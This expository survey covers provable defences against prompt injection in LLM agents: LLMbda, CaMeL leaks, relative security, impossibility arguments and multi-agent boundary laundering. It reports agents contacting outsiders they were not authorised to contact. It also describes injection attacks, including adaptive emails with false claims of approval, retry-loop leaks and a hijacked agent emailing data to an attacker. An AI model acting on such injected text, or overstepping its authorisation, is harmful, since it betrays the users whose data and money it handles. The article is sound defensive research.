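Suppose the agent answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3 for one secret, and with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5 for another. The larger probabilities for each answer are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so the two are compatible. If the agent instead answered "yes" 90% of the time for one secret and "no" 90% of the time for the other, the larger probabilities would add up to 1.8, and the theorem excludes any such program. Garby and colleagues also prove that the statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of the absolute differences between them), which measures the leak, is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the first example,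 that average is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, and the distance is exactly 0.15. Nothing leaks if every run finishes, but if checks stop many runs, the stopping can leak information about the secret.

The proof obtains ω from a second version of the language, which skips any computation as soon as its label rises above m and substitutes a blank value. Skipping never makes a visible result less likely, because a skipped computation cannot get stuck. The second version never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same ω from both starting points. That ω is therefore at least as large as both μ and ν.

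Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified all this. The theorems are about the same interpreter that runs the agents, so the gap between proof and software is unusually small. The proofs don't cover the network request to the model.

Without endorsement, the first theorem covers integrity as well as secrecy, so an attacker's input can affect whether the run finishes but not the trusted results. Endorsement deliberately lets such input affect trusted results, so it needs a second theorem. In that theorem, each label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and endorsement can change only the integrity part. The same property then holds for any observer who ignores integrity. A program can therefore endorse a stranger's text and act on it, but the endorsement cannot turn a secret into public data. The stranger's influence depends on what the program endorses. He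 controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits if it endorses one tag from a fixed list of eight, but there is no such limit if it endorses free text.

### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found two ways secrets can leak despite its labels, even when every input is labelled correctly.

One leak in CaMeL comes from a branch that the program does not take. For example, a program may have a public variable that an "if" statement changes only when a secret condition holds. When the condition holds, CaMeL's interpreter changes the variable and marks it as secret. When it does not hold, the interpreter never reaches the change, so the variable stays public. But its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false, and a later step can act on that value without failing any check. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. LLMbda avoids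 it in its conversations by stopping the run whenever code that depends on a secret tries to write to a public conversation.

Another remedy is to check the code before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* uses the type checker of the programming language Scala to ensure that code handling classified data cannot print, use the network or change anything outside its own scope. The variable in the example lies outside that scope, so the checker would reject the program whichever branch it would take.

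The other leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the model for a new one, but the retry loop is ordinary Python outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most tracking systems, including LLMbda, tolerate a leak of one bit per run. But in CaMeL each new attempt starts with clean labels, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, which presumably helps, but there is no proof that it does.

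Both leaks require a program with a particular structure. In CaMeL, an outsider cannot simply dictate such a program, because the privileged model writes the program from the user's request. The leaks are still real gaps in the tracking, and they show why a design that looks sound may need a proof.

### The banking test

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks to find out whether an agent under such strict rules can do anything useful. The agent tests its program on simulated data until it works, then runs it on the real accounts, which avoids the retry problem. The model that writes the program may include endorsements, but must choose them before the agent reads any outside data.

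The test paired each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran all 144 pairs three times on each of three models. The attacker succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs. Both successes were against GPT-5.2 on the same pair, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. This is an attack within permissions. The labels correctly marked the payment details as untrusted, but the program had endorsed them because it could not carry out the user's request otherwise. CaMeL's developers found the same case in their own tests and placed it outside their threat model.

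Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on two of the three models, with its policies on and with them off. They counted only CaMeL's completed runs, so the totals differ.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 65% | 2 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
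| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

The LLMbda agent thus completes about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its policies, and well over 1.5 times as many as CaMeL does with them. The gap is clearer under attack, because the unattacked figures are based on only 16 tasks and have error margins of around 20 percentage points or more. The two systems are also not fully comparable, because the LLMbda agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Endorsement doesn't fully explain the LLMbda agent's results, since the agent still completed 54.2% of unattacked tasks on MiMo-v2.5 without it.

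The attack figures are weaker evidence of security than they look. Even with CaMeL's policies off, attacks succeeded in only five of 622 runs. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool or file that a program written for the user's task would never use, so fixing the program in advance is normally enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels. On those, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded in two of 141 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for its resistance runs from 90% to 99.8%. The case for LLMbda's security therefore rests on the theorems. The banking test adds evidence that an agent can have the guarantees they prove and still complete its tasks.

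### Relative security

Dongol takes a different route, comparing the agent with a reference agent that never obeys untrusted content. Leaving aside some details about how runs start and end, the agent is relatively secure if, for any two values s₁ and s₂ of the secrets,

if Obs_agent(a, s₁) ≠ Obs_agent(a, s₂) for some a, then Obs_ref(b, s₁) ≠ Obs_ref(b, s₂) for some b

The attacker's input b to the reference agent can differ from a. This lets the calendar assistant meet the definition, but it also makes the definition more permissive than it first appears. Suppose an assistant tells callers whether a number they guess is the user's PIN, and an injection makes it send the PIN itself. For any two PINs, there is a guess that tells them apart, so the assistant counts as relatively secure, even though one message now reveals what might have taken thousands of guesses. Dongol gives a stricter version,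 uniform relative security, in which b may depend on a but not on the secrets. The PIN assistant does not meet this version, but his general theorems about revoking tools still hold under it.

An agent can satisfy relative security but violate explicit secrecy, or the reverse. The calendar assistant satisfies relative security but violates explicit secrecy, because the calendar itself goes into the message. An agent that sends one of two fixed messages according to a private note satisfies explicit secrecy, even if only an injection made the choice depend on the note. In that case, the agent violates relative security.

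### When to revoke a tool

Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that revokes a set R of tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, before that content reaches the model. If every call that an injection can trigger uses a tool in R, and nothing later restores those tools, the agent is relatively secure. The theorem holds for every plan and every way the model might mistake content for an instruction. In the example of Alice's account number, R contains the tool for fetching web pages, and Alice still gets her summary because the plan doesn't use the web. If a task required sending a reply after reading the email, revoking the sending tool would block that reply as well.

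Dongol considers an agent that reads a stranger's email and then a secret, and has to give up its sending tool at some point. Only giving up the tool before reading the email prevents a leak. If the agent gives it up after reading both, an injected call can send the secret first. If it gives it up between the two, an injected call can still send private data that the agent may already hold from an earlier session. A similar problem can occur when an agent handles one email after another. If the user's next instruction restores the sending tool while the previous email is still in the prompt, an injected call from that email can use it. The proof holds if the tool is restored only in a fresh session, in which the model retains nothing from the old one.

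The revocation theorem rests on a composition theorem, which sets separate conditions for the agent and the monitor. Let D be a class of requests that injections might make. The agent must behave exactly like the reference agent apart from requests in D, which it may make only after it has read untrusted content. The monitor must enter a denying state by the time of that read and stay in it until a fresh session begins. In that state it must refuse every request in D silently, without changing its own records. When both conditions hold, an injected request has no visible effect on the messages the attacker receives. The reference agent can wait while the request is made and refused, and the two agents' behavior still matches afterwards. Anyone who has proved the monitor's condition can reuse that proof with any plan.

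This theorem covers an agent combined with a monitor, not two defences combined with each other. Dongol shows that a combination of relatively secure parts is not always relatively secure. The email summariser is secure with only the inbox tool or only the web tool, but leaks with both. Removing a permission can even make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the agent's plan already sends a secret to the attacker, and an injection could send it by another route. While the plan's own message is allowed, the injection leaks nothing new. Once the monitor blocks that message, the injection is the only remaining leak, and the agent is no longer relatively secure. Relative security therefore has to be proved for the combination, even if it has been proved for each part.

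### Approving a tool and approving a message

Revoking tools doesn't help when the agent must send something after reading untrusted content, so many systems ask the user for approval. Dongol's examples show that the result depends on exactly what the user approves. If Alice approves a reply and the monitor then permits one message with any content, a hijacked model can use up that approval by sending her private data first. The monitor then blocks the reply she wanted to send.

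If the monitor permits only the exact message that Alice approved, the injection can send nothing else. Dongol proves that every approved reply is eventually sent and that no other message is, provided injections can trigger only the sending tool and the model eventually stops obeying them. The timing of the message can still leak information, but this leak is small in most settings. Exact approval is the better design, although Alice has to read each message.

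Limiting the number of messages has the same weakness as approving a tool. If the limit is one, an attacker can use it up first, so the limit protects the user only if the agent sends the planned message before it reads anything untrusted.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a working system with something close to exact approval. Each permission to release private data works once, for one sender, destination and payload, and only for particular versions of the sources and the policy. Its developers explicitly do not claim noninterference. They also do not claim to prevent untrusted data from redirecting the agent, because their system does not require a trusted plan.

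### Twenty-five verdicts

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small agents in Isabelle/HOL, another program that checks proofs. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for the other six, security depends on what the attacker sees or on what the model does. The development is about 31,600 lines long. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, Isabelle checked every proof, and the definitions and theorems in the paper were compared with their Isabelle versions by hand.

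Most of the ten "secure" verdicts cover only the particular attack in the example. For instance, an agent that may fetch only a newsletter's address is secure against the two injections that Dongol modelled, but he also describes another that leaks. It makes the agent fetch the newsletter if a secret has one value and attempt a forbidden call if it has the other, so an attacker who can see whether the permitted call happened learns the value. The refutations are stronger, because one successful attack is enough to show that a design can leak.

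Some of the 25 are models of familiar defences. Marking untrusted text fails whenever the marking preserves the text, because a worst-case model can react to the marked text as it would to the original. CaMeL-style tags stop a quarantined model from leaking private notes in a reply, however that model behaves, but in Dongol's example the monitor also blocks every honest reply. The tags don't stop a leak if the plan uses the quarantined model's answer to choose between two public messages. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to prevent this, but Dongol did not model it.

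As the refused replies suggest, none of these security definitions measures usefulness. A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and neither agent sends anything. Such a monitor also satisfies noninterference, and LLMbda's theorem holds trivially for a program that never finishes. A proof of security therefore has to come with a separate test of how many tasks the agent completes.

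### What the proofs take for granted

Relative security needs a trusted planner that fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. In the ordinary agent loop, the model picks each call after seeing the last result, so there is no fixed plan and therefore no reference agent. Dongol's theorems do not apply to such agents, which are a large share of those people use. FIDES and LLMbda do cover agents that choose each call as they go. In LLMbda, the planner need not be trustworthy as long as it endorses nothing, because the checks inside the tools also constrain a hijacked model. If the planner may endorse data, the integrity of the agent's actions depends on the planner's judgement.

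Other work proves parts of what a trusted planner requires. *PerMIT* (2026) contains a machine-checked lemma that a protected model receives text only from trusted sources, while everything else reaches it as a handle, a name that stands for data it cannot read. CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan itself by turning it into a finite set of states and testing it against rules such as

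AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

Here AG means "at every step of every possible run", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from a tainted source. CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds. It can therefore reject a safe plan, but this treatment does not cause it to miss a violation. CaMeLoT can show that a plan obeys the written rules, but not that the plan is what the user meant.

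Dongol's main theorem also covers only a hijacked model for which each injection triggers a single call and which obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Real models read error messages and try something else. The theorem excludes a model that decides when to obey based on a secret or the monitor's response, and a tool whose answer depends on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. If an injection can run a whole program that changes the plan's stored data, revoking tools is not enough, because a message the plan is permitted to send may then carry the secret. Dongol proves a version of the theorem for such programs, in which their changes are discarded and both what they read and what they call are restricted.

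Relative security also does not cover hijacking that leaks nothing. LLMbda's first theorem covers the integrity of results, but its second, which allows endorsement, protects only secrets. Dongol's revocation theorem covers the content and order of messages, and covers their timing only if the plan's course does not depend on the secrets. The LLMbda theorems describe a run's results but not how long it takes.

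Every proof that uses labels assumes that they are right. If a classifier supplies the labels, the guarantee can be at best probabilistic. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* gives an example in which a classifier assigns one message a 0.45 chance of being sensitive and another a 0.25 chance. A monitor that checks each message separately against a threshold of 0.5 would let the agent send both to an outside service. But the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 if they are never sensitive together. The paper's method computes an upper limit that holds however the errors are correlated, and compares that limit with the threshold.

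The error rates come from testing. If a detector makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the standard calculation gives an error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to inputs like those in the trials, and an attacker can choose different ones.

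## Arguments that no defence can exclude every attack

The proofs about labels and permissions cover what a monitor can guarantee if its labels are correct. Two papers from 2026 argue that some attacks will succeed anyway. The first is about a model that has to work out for itself where a piece of text came from, and the second is about an agent that may know where the text came from but cannot tell whether it is true. Keeping labels outside the model addresses the first argument but not the second.

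### Guessing the source from inside the model

A language model first turns every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the user or a stranger wrote it. Later layers mix in information about the word's position and the words around it, producing new lists of numbers called hidden states. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) ask how well anyone could recover a text's source from these numbers alone.

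Suppose that half the text is trusted and half is untrusted. Let P(z) be the probability that trusted text produces the internal state z, and Q(z) the same probability for untrusted text. The total variation distance between P and Q is

TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

where the sum runs over all possible states. It is 0 if P and Q are identical, and 1 if no state can come from both kinds of text. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing the source can reach is

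error = (1 − TV) / 2

Take an invented model with only three internal states:

| State | Probability for trusted text | Probability for untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Here TV = ½(0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6, so the error is (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. The best guesser achieves this by answering "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for C, and guessing at random for B. A guesser can also have a low average error and still be useless. If only 1% of the text were untrusted, the best guesser would call everything trusted, so it would be wrong 1% of the time but miss every attack.

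The formula is a standard result in statistics, so the argument depends on whether TV is below 1 in real models. It must be below 1 for single embeddings, because trusted and untrusted texts share words. Pant and colleagues compared system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the prompts' tokens also appeared in the messages, depending on how the model divides text into tokens. But models process tokens in context, and Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the two kinds of text also overlap in the hidden states, which carry that context.

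They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 system prompts and 300 user messages. They measured the maximum mean discrepancy, which is roughly how far apart two groups lie on average. It was 0.61 at the first layer they checked, peaked at 0.91 and fell to 0.76 at the last. This is weak evidence of overlap, because two groups can lie close together without sharing a single state, in which case the total variation distance (TV) would be 1. The prompts and messages also differed in subject and purpose, so the measurement does not isolate the effect of their source.

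Ye and colleagues have better evidence. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, on identical web text inside different role tags, so the probes could learn to tell roles apart only from the tags. They then tagged real user messages from 200 conversations as tool output. In four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. The probes' ratings also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes rated the injected request least like a user's to 70% where they rated it most like a user's. These results do not establish the value of TV, because a more powerful classifier might recover the tag from the same hidden states.

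### From confusion to impossibility

Pant and colleagues want a stronger conclusion, that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible inside such a model. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. It requires that the model's decisions about refusing requests, calling tools and writing to memory depend on what untrusted text means, and not on how an attacker encodes it. Let s be the trusted instructions and C the model's probabilities for those decisions, and write u ≡ u′ if two untrusted texts have the same meaning. The property is

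u ≡ u′ implies C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

There are endlessly many ways to encode the same meaning, and training covers only finitely many, so it cannot guarantee that the two sides are equal. But the proof's next step, that the two sides differ, does not follow, just as a program tested on only a thousand inputs may still be correct on all the others.

The property is also a poor match for prompt injection. A model could satisfy it while obeying every stranger's instruction, however encoded, and a model that resisted every attack would violate it if it were slightly more likely to refuse oddly formatted emails. In the paper's test, five attack techniques changed the length and wording of two small models' replies but, as Pant and colleagues acknowledge, not the decision to refuse.

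A more modest version of the argument still holds. Nobody has proved that a model can reliably recognise who is speaking, and the probe results suggest that current models are bad at it, which is a good reason not to make the model's own judgement the last line of defence.

A related theorem concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no wrapper can simultaneously be continuous (give similar prompts similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe. They give each prompt a danger score that varies smoothly, and call prompts below some threshold safe. A continuous wrapper that leaves all safe prompts unchanged must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the threshold. They need further assumptions to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through as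 well.

The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem, but few of the defences in use meet its conditions. The theorem requires a defence to be continuous, and a classifier that blocks a prompt outright is not. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude such classifiers, along with output filters and multi-component systems that may reject an input. Their result therefore doesn't limit what labels, classifiers and permissions can achieve together.

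### Why an outside label escapes

The software that fetches an email can record outside the model that the text came from an email, so the monitor doesn't have to infer this. In the formula, the monitor then receives the internal state together with its label. Trusted and untrusted text can never produce the same pair, because even when both produce state B, the pairs are (B, trusted) and (B, untrusted). In the example, TV rises from 0.6 to 1 and the error falls to 0, however much the states overlap.

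Pant and colleagues agree. Their theorem does not apply when a mechanism outside the model decides which tool calls to allow, or when text carries a provenance label that neither an attacker nor the model's computation can alter. But the label protects only the outside mechanism's decision. The model can still mistake a stranger's text for the user's, write a misleading summary or choose badly among the calls it is allowed to make.

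They also count *ASIDE* (2025) as an early example of the separation they recommend. It rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so that "send" in an email and "send" in the user's request start out as different numbers. But later layers still process both kinds of text together, and the reported benefit is better scores on separation tests. Unlike a monitor, the method does not stop a misled model from acting.

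### When the claim may be false

A correct provenance label shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Suppose the user has told the agent to pay approved refunds. The agent should then pay if the claim is true, but the same payment would be a fraud if it is false. The email need not contain any instruction to the agent. A system that prevents the agent from relying on the email at all would also block the honest refund.

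They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A patient's test results may go to her doctor, for example, but sending the same results to her employer would break the norms under which she gave the sample. The theory describes each flow by five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from disclosures to an agent's actions:

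| Parameter | Question about the action | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The colleague who wrote the email |
| Receiver | Who receives the result? | The colleague, who gets the money |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The employer, who pays |
| Information type | What action or transfer does the request involve? | A travel refund |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority may it happen? | The department head's approval |

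An attacker can give a false value for any of these five, as he does for the last one in the refund case. He can also argue that the action is in the user's interest without misstating any of them, for instance by claiming that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting.

### Two situations with the same evidence

Their theorem compares two situations, w⁺ and w⁻. In w⁺ the action is appropriate, and in w⁻ an attacker has made an inappropriate action look the same. Let O(w) be everything the agent can observe in situation w, including its records and the results of any checks. If O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), the agent must act with the same probability p in both. Therefore

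(chance of carrying out the attack) + (chance of blocking the honest request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

and at least one of the two chances is ½ or more. An agent that refuses 90% of such refunds stops 90% of the frauds and 90% of the honest claims. The proof takes only a few lines and applies equally to a human clerk.

This is the extreme case of the earlier formula. The two situations produce identical observations, so TV = 0, and the error is ½ if both are equally likely. A provenance label does not help, because both emails come from the same colleague through the same channel and get the same label. Authenticating the sender does not help either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a signature does not show that the contents are correct. A permission that capped each refund at $200 would limit the loss but would not separate fraudulent claims from honest ones.

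An agent can tell the two cases apart by verifying the approval. If it checks the expenses system or asks the department head, it observes something different in each case, and the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this. They do not claim to have proved that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment, since that depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm determines whether the action is appropriate. They expect the problem to persist because an attacker can invent unlimited contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them.

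That expectation is reasonable for an agent told to handle whatever arrives in an inbox, but much less convincing for one that pays only refunds already recorded in a system the attacker cannot reach. The paper's abstract goes further than its theorem in stating that an adversary "can always construct a context" in which a blocked flow appears legitimate.

The theorem also leaves out how often each kind of mistake happens and how much harm it does. Suppose, for illustration, that 999 of every 1,000 claimed approvals are true. Paying them all lets through one fraud, while refusing them all blocks 999 honest claims. A company might accept that fraud rate for taxi fares but verify every payment to a new supplier.

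### The paired emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built a dataset of 4,200 pairs of work emails, written by a language model, to test how existing defences handle false claims of authority. The emails in each pair differ by one clause. In one email, the clause claims that the user's assistant already has permission to reply. In the other, it makes no such claim, though it may say that an automated reply would be welcome. The researchers combined each email with two kinds of user request. One kind, such as a request for a summary, required the agent only to read the email, so it should not have sent anything. The other kind asked the agent to reply.

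They first tested two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen email with a false claim a higher risk score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.5. Both classifiers detect language typical of injections, which these emails did not contain. A developer could train a classifier to detect claims of authority, but it would also flag true claims.

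They then compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign 70B, a version of the same model with extra training to resist injection. The table gives the share of cases in which each model sent an email.

| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Read only | Claim of authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply | Claim of authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

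The right answer is 0% in the first two rows and close to 100% in the others. The model with resistance training did much worse on read-only requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught it to recognise the surface patterns of attacks, or may have been based on a simpler setting in which outside content never justifies an action. The experiment compared only one pair of models, so it can't show whether such training usually has this effect.

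The false claims added only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign, and most of the wrongly sent emails would have gone out without them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these models ignore the limits of a user's request than that false authority deceives them.

In another test, the researchers gave both models 4,300 human-written injections and told them to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. An operator who relies on the agent to report attacks would miss more of them with SecAlign.

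### A claim that the attacker can revise

The paper tests an adaptive attack on an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second copy of the model wrote the hostile emails and revised them using a judge's feedback. It had three independent runs of up to 15 rounds for each of 150 scenarios, all with read-only requests. The attack counted as successful if the assistant sent an email in any of the runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the dataset's original emails.

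The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases, so much of the improvement came from a better opening strategy rather than from revision. In the successful attacks, the assistant typically treated a permission claimed only in the email as if the user had granted it. The best emails also worked on other models without further changes, succeeding 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

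The assistant had very few defences. No monitor was in place, and its only tool was for sending email, so it could not check claims against any record. Its standing instructions told it to send email without asking the user whenever it judged this appropriate. A provenance label would have marked the whole email as untrusted, including the supposed permission, and a permission written from a request for a summary would not have allowed sending. The 96.7% figure therefore measures a model's unaided judgement. It is a warning for combined defences mainly where the task requires the agent to act on outsiders' claims, as the refund task does.

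A variant of the attack was meant to argue only that sending would serve the user, without falsely claiming permission. It rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the 79.0% figure as exploratory because the attacking model's messages repeatedly contained the prohibited claims of permission.

Agents also overstepped when nobody was attacking them. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do something it was authorised to do and also to contact an outsider, which it was not authorised to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted the outsider in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the count fell to 12 for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

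Examples of past requests also helped. In a further 300 scenarios, a user delegated a type of task and someone later asked the agent for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time when it had no history of legitimate requests and 7.0% when it had such a history. The improvement was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro (32.2% to 24.2%) and GPT-5.4 (36.2% to 24.5%). Some apparent gullibility is therefore uncertainty about what the user has authorised, and an explicit permission can remove much of that uncertainty.

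### What it would mean to separate instructions from data

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for agents that do complex work with many outside parties. Whether they are right depends partly on what separation means, which researchers have defined in quite different ways.

Abdelnabi had earlier helped to write one of them. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, move the same request from the instructions to the data and check whether the model still carries it out. In one test, the model has to judge the sentiment of a passage into which the researchers have inserted a request for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question when it should have analysed it. The score is

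separation = (requests answered in the instructions but not in the data) / (requests answered in the instructions)

Nine models of that period scored between 13% and 73% without special measures. Fine-tuning raised the average of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50.0% of the requests they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%. These scores are now of historical interest, but the definition remains a problem because it counts answering any request in the data as a failure, even when the user wants the agent to act on a meeting request in an email.

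*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) defines separation as a property of the whole system. An authenticated channel, never the content, must determine whether an input is a command or data. The system must be able to check this before it acts, and nothing classed as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. Under this definition, no model has to guess the source of an input, but someone has to choose which operations to reserve. Reserving calendar changes, for example, would stop a stranger from filling the calendar, but it would also stop the agent from adding a meeting that a stranger proposes.

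Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, regard the definition as an open problem. They ask whether anyone can state it precisely, whether developers could build a capable and affordable model that provably obeys it, and whether current versions of it capture what goes wrong in prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by a group that includes some of the same researchers, also asks how an agent could still take on new instructions during a task.

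A ban on following instructions in data is too strict, because an agent follows such instructions when it learns to use a tool from the documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarises both. They argue that this differs from an injection in who supplied the text and how far it changes the task. The ban is also too weak, because an agent that obeys no outside instruction can still imitate a misleading example in a tool's description.

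The problem has been compared to that of web pages that load outside scripts. A browser can identify the address each script came from and restrict what the script does. Labels and permissions play roughly the same roles for agents, but there is no agreed rule for deciding which new instructions an agent should accept.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that such a rule cannot be based on the content of an action. One author wrote a legitimate scenario for each of the 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web. For example, changing the recipient of a regular payment could be theft, or it could follow a change in billing details. A few of the scenarios are strained, such as splitting $30,000 into transfers of under $10,000 to stay within a daily limit, but most are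 ordinary.

Their main remedy for indirect injection is to check who issued the command, which labels can do. This check would be enough for those 45 tasks, since the command would come from the user in the legitimate version and from a stranger's text in the attack. But it would not be enough for the refund, because the user did issue that command and the lie is about whether anyone approved the payment.

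## Whether protection survives between agents, in memory and in shortened records

Checking who issued a command works only if the record of who issued it is still attached when the check runs. CaMeL keeps its tags inside its interpreter, and FIDES keeps its labels in the software around one agent. When an agent passes text to another agent, writes a note for a later session or shortens a long conversation, the text loses its label unless a developer has built something to carry it over. The next component may then treat a stranger's text as the user's.

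### One agent's data as another's instruction

Many systems divide a job among several agents. An orchestrator takes the user's request and calls specialised agents as if they were tools, and each of these agents treats its caller as its user. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a system is secure if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

They define security through control-flow integrity, a term from software security. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the results of earlier calls. An agent or a system of agents has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A single CaMeL agent has this property.

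In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's protection failed when three agents using it worked together. The user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and an attacker had planted text in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, since neither privileged model saw the database's contents. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as its user's instruction and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. The agents ran without CaMeL's optional policies, but a policy that trusts recipients named by the user would not have helped, because the attacker's address now appeared in what looked like the user's request.

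Protecting each agent separately stops attacks that have to take over the agent that first reads the hostile text. The researchers tried one such attack five times, and it failed every time.

Their general claim is that a hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even if each agent has the property by itself. The claim needs an "expressivity assumption" about what users can ask for. For any tool an agent has, including other agents, some instruction must make the agent call it and return the result. For any two tools, which can be the same one, some instruction must make the agent call the first and use its result in the call to the second.

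The proof starts from an agent that has the untrusted tool. If there is an agent below it, some instruction makes the first agent read from the tool and put the result into its request to the lower agent. If there is an agent above it, the higher agent can call the first agent once to get the result, then again with a request that includes the result. In both cases, an agent's plan depends on untrusted data.

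This shows that at least one request exposes the system, but not that most do or that attackers will often succeed. Dongol's composition theorem does not help because it covers only the combination of one agent with its monitor. The result assumes that agents can put tool results into their requests to each other, so the way to avoid it is to prevent them from doing so.

### Carrying the labels across

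The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every call between agents into a message and a set of named variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the message but cannot see the variables' contents, although its program can use them. The interpreter ensures that the message does not depend on any tool's output and that the variables keep their tags when they arrive. In the example, the orchestrator would have to put the summary in a variable and send a fixed message asking the receiving agent to pass it to Julie.

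Every agent's plan then depends only on trusted text. Replacing each call to an agent with that agent's plan, all the way down the hierarchy, gives one plan for the whole system. This plan depends only on the original request and other trusted information.

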